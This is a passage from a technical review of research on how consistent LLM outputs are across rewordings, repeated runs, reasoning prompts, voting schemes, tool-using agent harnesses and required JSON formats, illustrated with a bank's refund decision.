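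The paper also argues that constraints on reasoning provably reduce variation. Information theory supports only the weaker claim that extra information reduces uncertainty on average, and a particular restriction can increase it. Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each. Two runs will follow the same line 81.5% of the time. If a prompt rules out the most common line and leaves the other two equally likely, that figure drops to 50%.

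The choice of steps mattered in the experiments too. Summary lengths varied more when the prompt asked for irrelevant intermediate results than when it asked for relevant ones. When Xie and colleagues let the model choose its own intermediate steps, stability was 7.87, versus 9.29 with their full prompt. So telling a model to think before answering is not enough to make its answers repeat. For the hotel complaint, "list every date on which the customer contacted the bank" is a more promising instruction than "explain your thinking first".

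### Labels that hold while the format breaks

Rewording the instructions can change a model's decision, the format of its answer, or both. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured the two separately. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. The answer had to be a JSON object containing the label, a quotation of 5 to 10 words from the item, and three shorter phrases copied from it. They worded the instructions in four ways without changing the rules and ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.2. They did not enforce the format or repair the output.

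Qwen2.5-7B shows the split most clearly:

| Wording | Readable JSON | All rules met | Same label as under the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 50.3% | |
| Rewording 1 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| Rewording 2 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| Rewording 3 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 95.3% |

Under the first rewording, the model nearly always chose the same category as before, but software could rarely have read its answer. In one example, it correctly labelled an item about golf's Ryder Cup as sports but left out the square brackets around its three phrases, which made the JSON invalid. Chance doesn't explain the drop in readable answers, because when Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original wording three times, Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98% of items and gave the same label in all three for 98%.

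The same rewordings affected other models differently. Mistral-7B produced readable JSON at least 96% of the time under all four, while Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 95% to 15% under one. A developer who tested one wording on one model would have learned little about other wordings or models. Larger commercial models may follow format requests more reliably, since 98.4% of the outputs Lee and Park collected in their main experiments counted as valid.

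The paper's "execution agreement" for Qwen is 16% between the original wording and the first rewording, but most of this agreement must come from pairs in which both outputs broke a rule. The paper's definition suggests that both outputs obeyed the rules, but fewer than 1% of outputs under the rewording obeyed them all. Olmo-3-7B's results were also consistent mostly because its outputs kept failing. Whether they met the rules stayed the same across three runs for 95% of items, but only 12% of outputs met them.

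Constrained decoding would have supplied the missing brackets. It would have helped less with the other rules, because an ordinary schema can require a list of phrases but can't check whether they come from the article. Even where the JSON was readable, the best combination of model and wording met every rule in only 58% of outputs. The study reports how often labels agreed, but not how often they were correct.

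### How many repeats are enough

Ten or sixteen runs can easily miss a rare change. If the decision on a case changes in one run out of 20, ten runs will all agree 60% of the time. For the same reason, the 100% figures in the IBM study, each based on 16 runs, are compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and recorded whether each model refused, partly complied or complied. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The decision changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. At a temperature of zero, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at a temperature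 of 1. A developer who raises the temperature therefore needs more repeats to learn what a model usually decides.

Some of the measured instability comes from the judge, a second model that Larsen used to sort the answers into the three categories. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave word-for-word identical answers to 154 requests across all five runs, but the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests. Xie and colleagues' stability scores also depend on judge models, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a tenth of a point. A pipeline whose code reads the "action" field directly doesn't have this problem.

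### Repeatable answers that depart from the reference

More runs give a better estimate of how often a model repeats an answer, but they can't show whether the answer is right. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) used a task with a reference answer. Biologists often compare gene activity in two kinds of tissue and use statistical software to judge which differences are likely to be real. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results from one such comparison, between lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them, and asked them to select genes from it. The reference answer came from applying fixed statistical rules to the same table. Each prompt asked for JSON only and was run ten times at a temperature of zero.

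One prompt asked for the 20 most promising genes among 127 borderline candidates. Each model made the same selection in all ten runs. Riasat scored agreement with the reference by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either list. Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 0.14 (five shared genes, for two lists of 20) and Claude 0.00.

These scores are an imperfect measure of correctness because the prompt told the models to weigh both the size of each difference and its statistical significance, but the reference ranked genes by significance alone. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction better than its score of 0.14 suggests, and Gemini may have scored perfectly by ignoring the size of the differences.

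The results were less ambiguous in a separate ranking task, where Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that weren't in the table. They looked like gene identifiers and recurred from run to run, so a pipeline that checked only format and repeatability would have accepted them.

No gene in the table met the strictest threshold, so the right answer to that prompt was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave that answer. Claude's score of zero implies that it named at least one gene, although Riasat describes the result as a failure to recover genes.

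The study also reports strong sensitivity to wording, but the two prompts behind that finding differ in substance. One asks the model to balance the two criteria, while the other asks it to rank mainly by the size of the difference. Gemini's lists for the two prompts scored only 0.08 for overlap, but a model that followed both instructions might produce lists that different. Claude's list didn't change. Researchers need to check that two prompts ask for the same thing before they treat a change between them as instability.

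The study also cannot show that JSON made the answers repeat, because it had no free-text condition. At a temperature of zero, the models might have been just as repeatable without a required format. The IBM study had no free-text condition either.

Repeating the prompt a hundred times would probably have produced more invented identifiers. Riasat found the invented ones by looking up each identifier in the input table, which ordinary code can do with little computation. A bank could use the same kind of lookup to check that every date and amount in a decision appears in the customer's file. To check whether the refund itself is right, the bank needs test cases with known correct outcomes.

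## Experiments on step-by-step instructions

Written reasoning can make a decision more repeatable or less so, depending on how reliably it includes the fact that settles the case. Suppose the bank asks its model only for an action, and the model refunds the hotel charge in 60% of runs and rejects the claim in the rest. Two runs then agree 52% of the time. The bank now asks the model to list every customer contact first and then choose an action. If the phone call is on the list, the model refunds the charge 95% of the time, and if it isn't, 5% of the time. When 95% of lists include the call, the refund rate rises to about 90% and agreement to 83%.

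The same instruction can make the model's decisions less consistent in an easy case. Suppose that without any reasoning, the model refunds in 95% of runs, with about 90% agreement. If only 80% of the lists include the call, the refund rate drops to 77% and agreement to 65%.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for unstable moments inside single answers. For each token, they added the shift in the model's probabilities since the previous token to a measure of how evenly those probabilities were spread. The highest total became the answer's instability score. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one on school mathematics problems, the wrong answer had the higher score 66% to 74% of the time. Answers with an early peak could still be correct, but a late peak more often preceded an error, perhaps because little text remained in which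 to recover. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the main experiments stopped answers at 128 tokens, so the pattern may not hold for the much longer reasoning of current models.

### Demanding a short answer

Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, tested the effect of prompts that discourage reasoning. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two models from 2024 that usually write out their steps on mathematics problems without being asked. To stop the models from relying on remembered answers, they changed the numbers and stories in GSM8K, a common set of school mathematics problems. Adding "Please only provide the final answer" cut accuracy from about 95% to 46% for Llama and 38% for Qwen. Both models still solved around 70% of the two-step problems, but far fewer of the longer ones.

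To test reliability, Tang and colleagues gave each problem four answer options and presented them in all 24 possible orders. The order doesn't affect the calculation, so a model that has solved the problem should pick the same number every time. They counted a problem as solved only if the model picked the right answer in a required number of the 24 trials. When Llama had to give a short answer, raising the requirement from 12 trials to 24 reduced its accuracy by 60%. The share of problems on which it gave the same answer, right or wrong, fell from 80% to 20%. When it didn't have to keep its answer short, both figures stayed stable. Qwen showed the same pattern.

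These trials varied the order of the options, so they measured something closer to wording instability than to run-to-run instability. Both models picked option B too often and did worst when the right answer was A or D. A model that always picked B would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders. If the bank's prompt always lists the four actions in the same order, repeated runs won't reveal such a bias, but shuffling the list will.

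The drop in accuracy depended on the wording of the request. Accuracy was 87% for Llama and 39% for Qwen with "Answer directly, no thinking required", but above 93% for both with "A simple answer will do". Llama sometimes reasoned despite the request, which protected its accuracy.

A general instruction to reason recovered little of the lost accuracy. On the original GSM8K problems, adding "Let's think step by step" as a standing instruction raised Llama only from 47% to 50% and left Qwen at 42%. The models still followed the user's request for a bare answer. A standing instruction that addressed this conflict, by telling the model to apologise for not giving a short answer and then reason step by step, raised Llama to 91% and Qwen to 95%. Tang and colleagues measured the accuracy these instructions produced but not their effect on the 24-order test.

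A schema with "action" as its only field probably has a similar effect on a model that doesn't reason before it starts its output. Letting the model reason first is one way to regain accuracy.

### Built-in and prompted reasoning

Developers have trained many newer models to reason before giving a visible answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared this built-in reasoning with reasoning requested in the prompt. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Each model answered each question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without reasoning.

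A model that gets a question right once in eight attempts is much less useful than one that gets it right every time. Calderon and colleagues therefore estimated the share of questions that a model would probably answer correctly in at least a given fraction of eight attempts. In practice, a question passes the most lenient version of this test if at least one of its eight answers is right, and a strict version if at least seven are.

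Reasoning raised the lenient score for all 12 models in this comparison. On the strict versions, the models diverged:

| Models | Type of reasoning | Effect on repeated correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 families | Built-in | More repeatable |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | Modestly more repeatable |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | Prompted | Less repeatable |

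For the Gemma models, reasoning made it more likely that at least one answer was right, but less likely that nearly all were. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of answers. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times without reasoning might, with reasoning, give two right answers and several different wrong ones.

Built-in thinking appears to work differently, by helping a model retrieve facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that precedes it. In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not reliably recalled from a question alone. For facts that were not stored, the figure was below 20%. Thinking made correct answers more repeatable, which a wider spread of answers alone could not have done.

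The training may not explain the difference, because the Gemma models also differ from the GPT-5 and Gemini models in size, data and other training. Calderon and colleagues call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. Their score also counts only correct answers, so it would rise if reasoning replaced eight identical wrong answers with eight identical right ones, even though the answers would be no more repeatable.

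The losses for Gemma 3 are consistent with the short-path results. A model is unlikely to solve a five-step arithmetic problem reliably without working through the steps. But it may well answer a question about one fact reliably without reasoning, and then prompting it to reason mostly adds chances for error.

### Five reasoning templates

The choice of reasoning instruction matters even for newer models, though the measured differences are small. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked the two models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, such as whether a mother can pass it on through breastfeeding. They submitted each question 30 times in plain form and 30 times with each of five reasoning templates, all at a temperature of 1. Using the same kind of similarity score as Lee and Park, they averaged the 30 answers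 for each template and compared the averages:

| Template | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 0.955 | 0.969 |
| Compare the possible explanations | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Infer intuitively from historical cases | 0.966 | 0.961 |
| Analyse the mechanics | 0.957 | 0.964 |
| Start with a prior belief and update it | 0.962 | 0.965 |

All ten scores exceeded 0.95, but the template had a statistically significant effect in both models. "Think step by step" scored lowest for GPT-5 and second highest for Gemini, so a template chosen by testing one model may not suit another. The template that asked for a comparison of the possible explanations ranked in the top two for both.

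GPT-5 scored 0.962 across the templates but 0.932 when it answered the same plain question repeatedly. The template score is probably higher because it compares averages of 30 answers, while the repetition score compares individual answers. Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that averaging smooths out the variation between runs, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that changing the template made GPT-5's answers more alike.

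The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that answers to each template vary as much as answers to the plain question. The published scores run from 0 to 1, but the similarity behind them runs from −1 to 1. If *C* is the similarity between averages on that scale and *s* the similarity between repeated answers, two individual answers under different templates have an expected similarity of about

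$$C\left(s + \frac{1-s}{30}\right) = 0.924 \times 0.869 \approx 0.80$$

That is 0.90 on the published scale, lower than the 0.932 for repeating the plain question. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.94, compared with 0.968 for repetition. Answers are therefore likely to differ more when a user switches templates than when they repeat a question. The experiment didn't test whether the answers were accurate.

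### Majority voting and shared errors

If a model's reasoning leads to different answers on different runs, a developer can sample several and return the most frequent one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. It works when correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports that on difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B was right 34% of the time with a single answer and 50% of the time with a vote over many.

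Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most frequent. Suppose the bank's model can answer only "refund" or "reject", "refund" is right, and each decision comes from a vote over five independent runs:

| Situation | One run correct | Vote correct | Two single runs agree | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, occasional slips | 80% | 94% | 68% | 89% |
| Full file, model usually overlooks the call | 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |
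| Call note missing | 5% | 0.1% | 90.5% | 99.8% |

Voting makes the decision more repeatable in all three situations, but more accurate only where most runs were already right. When the call note is missing, all five runs read the same incomplete file and make the same error. Adding more runs would only make rejection more certain.

Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, found many such confident errors. He asked GPT-OSS-20B 181 questions that require combining several facts, chosen because a smaller model had repeatedly failed on them, and sampled five answers to each. The vote was right on 18 of 84 questions (21%) when at least four answers agreed, and on 23 of 74 (31%) when agreement was moderate. Chance could easily produce this difference, which Jourlin calls an agreement paradox. Selecting hard questions also removed many easy ones on which the samples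 would have agreed on the right answer.

Agreement was more informative on the full set of 500 questions. Jourlin kept Phi-4's answer when at least four of the model's five samples agreed, and otherwise sent the question to a second model, GPT-OSS-20B. This gave 55% correct answers, compared with 52% when he sent the same share of questions, chosen at random, to GPT-OSS-20B. Disagreement among samples can therefore help a bank decide which cases to check again.

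### Prefix consistency

Ordinary voting gives every answer the same weight. Iwase and colleagues instead cut each piece of reasoning at the three-quarter point, have the model write the rest again, and give more weight to answers it reaches both times. They call this agreement "prefix consistency."

Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of mathematics or science problems. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, 66% of right answers recurred, compared with 22% of wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same questions, where 45% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones recurred.

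These rates could rescue the case in which the bank's model usually overlooks the call. With two possible answers, a sample whose original and rewritten endings disagree gives both answers equal weight and so has no effect on the result. Only the samples whose endings agree matter. If the GPT-OSS-120B rates applied, 26% of samples would support "refund" twice (0.40 × 0.66) and 13% would support "reject" twice (0.60 × 0.22). The weighted vote would choose the refund, provided there were enough samples. In general, it finds the right answer if

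$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of single answers that are right, and $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers return. At these rates the threshold is about 25%, compared with 50% for ordinary voting.

The method can also save computation. In experiments by Iwase and colleagues, it needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to come close to ordinary voting's best accuracy. It helped least where single answers were already nearly as accurate as the vote. With one model that was right 90% of the time on a mathematics contest, the method needed 1.4 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

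Prefix consistency doesn't help when the call note is missing. The rewritten ending relies on the same incomplete file, so it will probably reach "reject" as often as the original did. If each ending independently had a 95% chance of reaching "reject", both endings would reject the refund in about 90% of samples and both would support it in only 0.25%.

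## Repeated-run experiments on agents that use tools

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions by calling tools, which are functions the developer provides, such as a search of the bank's call records. The model names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a customer number and a date range. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then calls another tool or gives its final answer. Two runs that reach the same decision may have used different tools or searched for different things.

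### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested which parts of an agent's run repeat by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as finding Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting had moved. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so all the variation came from the models.

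One measure compares the order of the tool names. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence into the other's:

$$\text{sequence similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

Suppose one run on the hotel complaint calls `read_complaint`, `find_calls` and `send_decision`, and another skips `find_calls`. The two sequences differ by one edit and the longer one has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

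The other measure compares the arguments of the tool calls at each position. It divides the number of field-and-value pairs that both tool calls contain by the number of distinct pairs in the two. If two runs search the same customer's phone calls up to 12 April, but one search starts on 3 March and the other on 1 April, they share two of four distinct pairs and score 0.5. Because the second search starts later, it misses the phone call of 20 March.

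Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Part of that gap comes from how the two are measured. When one run skips `find_calls`, its decision is compared with the other run's search at the second position, and that position scores about zero even if both runs send identical decisions. Values must also match exactly, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different.

Only sequence similarity predicted success. When it was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The correlation between argument consistency and success was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. But a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so skipping one could lower both the similarity and the success rate. The scoring checked only selected arguments, often against loose patterns.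 For "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", any use of the calendar tool was enough. A bad date range in an unchecked field would not have counted as an error.

Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, because 60% of divergences began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so the first two make up most of a typical run.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar link between consistency and success in 8,000 runs of a question-answering agent. Four models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different paths in ten runs of the same question. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took one or two paths, and 41% to 65% where they took four or more. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions produce both more paths and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened for three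 models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In Mehta's experiment, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the four models then answered 54% to 62% of the questions and got 87% to 88% of those right. This filter can't catch an error that a model repeats in all three runs. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, a model took at most two paths and still usually gave a wrong answer.

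### Stable decisions on changing evidence

Newer models also repeat their decisions more reliably than the steps behind them. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. The agents had to assess suspicious transactions or deal with faulty data records. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case:

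| What the comparison covers | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of the extra variation is harmless, such as different wording in a note to a colleague. In one case, however, different wording in a search changed the evidence available to Claude, even though its decision stayed the same. In all three runs, Claude called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case, but it worded its search for earlier fixes differently. One search found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation.

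A stable tool order doesn't guarantee a stable decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B used the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but changed its decision. On the faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tool order in all three for only 26%.

### Fixed states and a checked plan

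The agents in these studies could choose their own steps. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether runs become more alike when a harness, the control software around the agent, restricts that choice.

The experiment tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B on two tasks. One was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. The other was to classify ten contract clauses by keyword. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order: load the data, check it, calculate or classify, and report. Each model did each task 100 times under each of three conditions, at a fixed low temperature.

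In the first condition, the agent chose its tools freely. The second added four restrictions:

- The software moved through a fixed sequence of states, one for each step.
- Each state allowed only one tool, and the model had to call it.
- Code checked the form of the tool's output before moving to the next state.
- If the check failed, the software repeated the step up to a fixed limit and then stopped the run.

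The third condition added a structured plan. Before calling any tool, the model had to write a JSON list that paired each state with its tool. Code compared the list with the fixed sequence and, if they didn't match, prompted the model again up to twice. After two failed retries, it stopped the run.

Dhage's strictest measure is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common record for that model, task and condition:

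| Task and model | Free agent | First harness | Harness with structured plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

According to Dhage's tests, the first harness helped Gemma on the loans but made no clear difference to Qwen, and it hurt both models on the contract. The evidence for these effects may be weaker than Dhage's permutation test suggests. That test gave p-values of 0.006 for Gemma's improvement on the loans, 0.038 for Qwen's decline on the contract and less than 0.001 for Gemma's decline on the contract. An ordinary two-sided comparison of the published rates gives about 0.07, 0.08 and 0.01.

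Adding the structured plan brought three of the four combinations to 1.000. The results list the fourth, Qwen on the loans, at 0.980 because the model failed to call the required tool in two runs, even after retries. The abstract, however, reports 1.000 for all four.

### How much of the gain comes from the log

Dhage traced the first harness's mixed results to the plan that the model wrote before starting work. The harness recorded this plan but didn't restrict its wording, so a plan containing "load_document" didn't match one containing "Load Document", even if both runs then did the same thing.

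The structured plan removes this mismatch partly by changing what is recorded. Once a plan passes the check, the system logs the standardised list of states and tools in place of the model's own words. Each task has only one permitted sequence, with one tool per state, so every accepted plan for a task produces the same log entry. The design therefore makes the logged plans agree perfectly, even if the agent carries out the task as before.

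A fair comparison would standardise or delete the plans in all three conditions and then recompute the rates. Dhage doesn't report this, but the paper's other results indicate the likely outcome. With or without the first harness, between 97% and 100% of runs succeeded, and the successful runs already agreed fully or almost fully in tool order, states and output. The recomputed rates would therefore probably be close to 1 in every condition, so the structured plan could add at most a few percentage points. Most of Gemma's apparent rise from 0.38 to 1.000 on the contract task would disappear.

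Khatchadourian's older records also suggest that the tool order had little room to improve. In those records, Qwen-2.5-7B repeated its tool order 99.6% of the time at a temperature of zero, on different tasks and without Dhage's harness. When software forces the order, high agreement is not evidence about the model. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) excludes such agents from its comparison of how well agents follow their plans because their software enforces the structure by design.

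Ignoring a plan's wording can be reasonable if no later step depends on it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that two results should count as equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step uses, but they also want developers to fix the list of those properties before the run. Khatchadourian similarly warns against discarding fields merely to improve an agreement score. Dhage's first two conditions kept a field that the third condition standardised, so the rates don't measure the same thing.

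Dhage's broader index also doesn't compare the arguments that the agent passes to its tools. It averages four scores, for the plan, the tool order, the states and the output. It is unclear from the paper whether the exact-match rate includes arguments. Without comparing arguments, the bank could check that the agent searched the call records, but not that it searched the right dates.

Logging can hide variation in other ways. In the experiments for *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the model's answer. Several unreadable answers would therefore look like perfect agreement. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from the records of 48 runs that had agreed perfectly. The shortened records still agreed perfectly. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished,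 revealed every deletion.

### Tokens and waiting time

The harness reduced token use for both models but made only Gemma slower. The table shows the changes after Dhage added the structured plan:

| Task and model | Tokens, compared with free agent | Tokens, compared with first harness | Time, compared with free agent | Time, compared with first harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | −14.8% | +2.4% | −14.2% | −12.1% |
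| Contract, Qwen | −16.7% | +3.1% | −24.7% | −21.2% |
| Loans, Gemma | −15.9% | +4.7% | +47.0% | +23.6% |
| Contract, Gemma | −16.5% | +3.8% | +41.4% | +14.7% |

The first harness produced all of the token savings, and the structured plan then increased token use slightly. The first harness had already made Gemma about 20% slower than the free agent.

Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but didn't count the attempts. The token figures offer little support for this, because frequent retries should have increased token use by more than 4% or 5%. Qwen's speed is also hard to explain, since it used more tokens than with the first harness but finished sooner. Both models ran on a shared commercial service, and changes in its load may explain some of the differences. A bank would have to measure the delay on its own servers.

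### Replaying a saved run

Dhage builds on a much smaller earlier study of scientific work, *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026). In R-LAM, the model proposes each action in a fixed format. Software checks the action, carries it out and saves its inputs and outputs. Sureshkumar compared this system with an ordinary script and with a model-driven pipeline without these controls. All three loaded a standard breast cancer dataset, analysed and rescaled it, trained a simple classifier and measured its accuracy. Sureshkumar repeated each experiment only five to ten times, with the model's temperature set to zero.

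All three pipelines reached an accuracy of 0.9877. A pipeline counted as reproducible if it could return identical outputs from its saved records without running the steps again. R-LAM scored 1 on this measure, and the uncontrolled pipeline scored 0 because it saved no records. The score doesn't measure the model's stability, since saved outputs stay the same however much the model varies between runs.

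Sureshkumar also scored variation between repeated runs, but only as present or absent. The uncontrolled pipeline counted as variable, though it chose the same five steps as R-LAM and reached the same accuracy. Sureshkumar doesn't say which outputs differed. The two model-driven pipelines also gave the model different information, because only R-LAM included the steps already completed. According to the summary table, the uncontrolled pipeline preserved a record of failed actions, but according to the text, it kept no structured record of them.

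Replay is still useful for audits. If the hotel customer appealed, the bank could use saved records to show which call records the agent had searched and what it had found, but not whether the agent would make the same search if it handled the complaint again.

### Tasks without a fixed path

Dhage's tasks always have the same four steps and a known answer, so a fixed sequence can't be the wrong one. The hotel complaint is less predictable. Suppose the bank's sequence is to load the file, check the dates, apply the refund rule and report. If the call note is missing from the file, the agent should search the call records before applying the rule. A harness without a state for that search would make the agent reject the claim every time. Adding the state would solve this, but the developer would have to anticipate that the note might be missing.

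Agents may also vary most on the kind of task that Dhage left out. *ContractBench* (2026) tested agents at a temperature of zero, with a simulated clock. Most of the variation between runs came from eight of the 33 tasks and was concentrated where the agent had to adapt its timing to expiring data or limits on how often it could make requests. The other 25 tasks gave nearly the same result every time.

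*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a branching task. Its agent had to assign an internet address to a device on a mobile network. The agent was to check that the device was authorised, look for a reserved address, and request a new one only if it found none. The study compared three ways of giving the model these steps with a single tool that ran the whole procedure in ordinary code. The single tool produced the most correct runs, and its remaining errors came mainly from the smallest model calling it more than once. However, every request in the test concerned a device with a reserved address, so the correct path never changed.

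A fixed path can also improve results without making them reliable. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used code to set the order of work in a travel-planning test and called the model only for limited sub-tasks. Only 35.56% of their system's travel plans passed, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system when both used Claude Sonnet 4.

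## Experiments that compare accuracy with and without a required format

Researchers test whether a required format makes answers better or worse by giving a model the same problems with and without the format and checking both sets of answers against a key. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early claim of harm in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested five models of the time and concluded that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more.

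Their results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, look dramatic for some models. Each accuracy figure is an average over several wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Free text | JSON, fields not specified | JSON, fields specified | JSON answers that did not parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
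| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors don't explain the losses, since GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors. But for Claude and Llama, the share of unparsed answers is nearly as large as the loss. If both columns describe the same outputs, these two models may have lost more points to invalid output than to worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues used a second model to extract answers from untidy text, which should have recovered some of these answers, but JSON scores improved further when a model first repaired the broken outputs.

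The order of the fields also caused some of the harm. On a task that involves giving the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response when the service's JSON mode was on, so it answered without working anything out first. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, and it considerably improved Gemini's accuracy in choosing among 49 diagnoses.

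Will Kurt later challenged this comparison, as Yuan, Zhao and colleagues recount in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025). Kurt ran new experiments on the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the results. He attributed the original losses to prompts that differed in more than the format.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

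Lee and colleagues tested whether the loss comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. They compared free text, a format request alone, and the same request plus constrained decoding, across ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and a separate test measured writing quality.

The six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of those, asking for the format was enough to produce the effect, and in the other 3 it appeared only with enforcement. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Showing the model a full description of the format, or worked examples, did not eliminate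 this loss.

The averages understate the effect of enforcement on one common combination, JSON and mathematics. Enforcement increased the accuracy loss there from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B, from 9.1 to 15.6 for Qwen3-8B, and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. It made little difference to two of the other three models. Across the whole set, the request is the main cause of the loss, but a developer who uses JSON for calculations can't assume that enforcement won't reduce accuracy further.

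*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on GPT-OSS-20B (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies largely agree on the effect of enforcement on Qwen3-8B, the only model they share, where Lee and colleagues found an average drop of about 2 points. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that Lee and colleagues didn't test.

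Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when their format was broken. Enforcing the format lowered average accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text, but raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Enforcement may therefore help a pipeline that can't read malformed answers. If validity and correctness were independent, it would raise the share of outputs that are both valid and correct from 32% to 51%.

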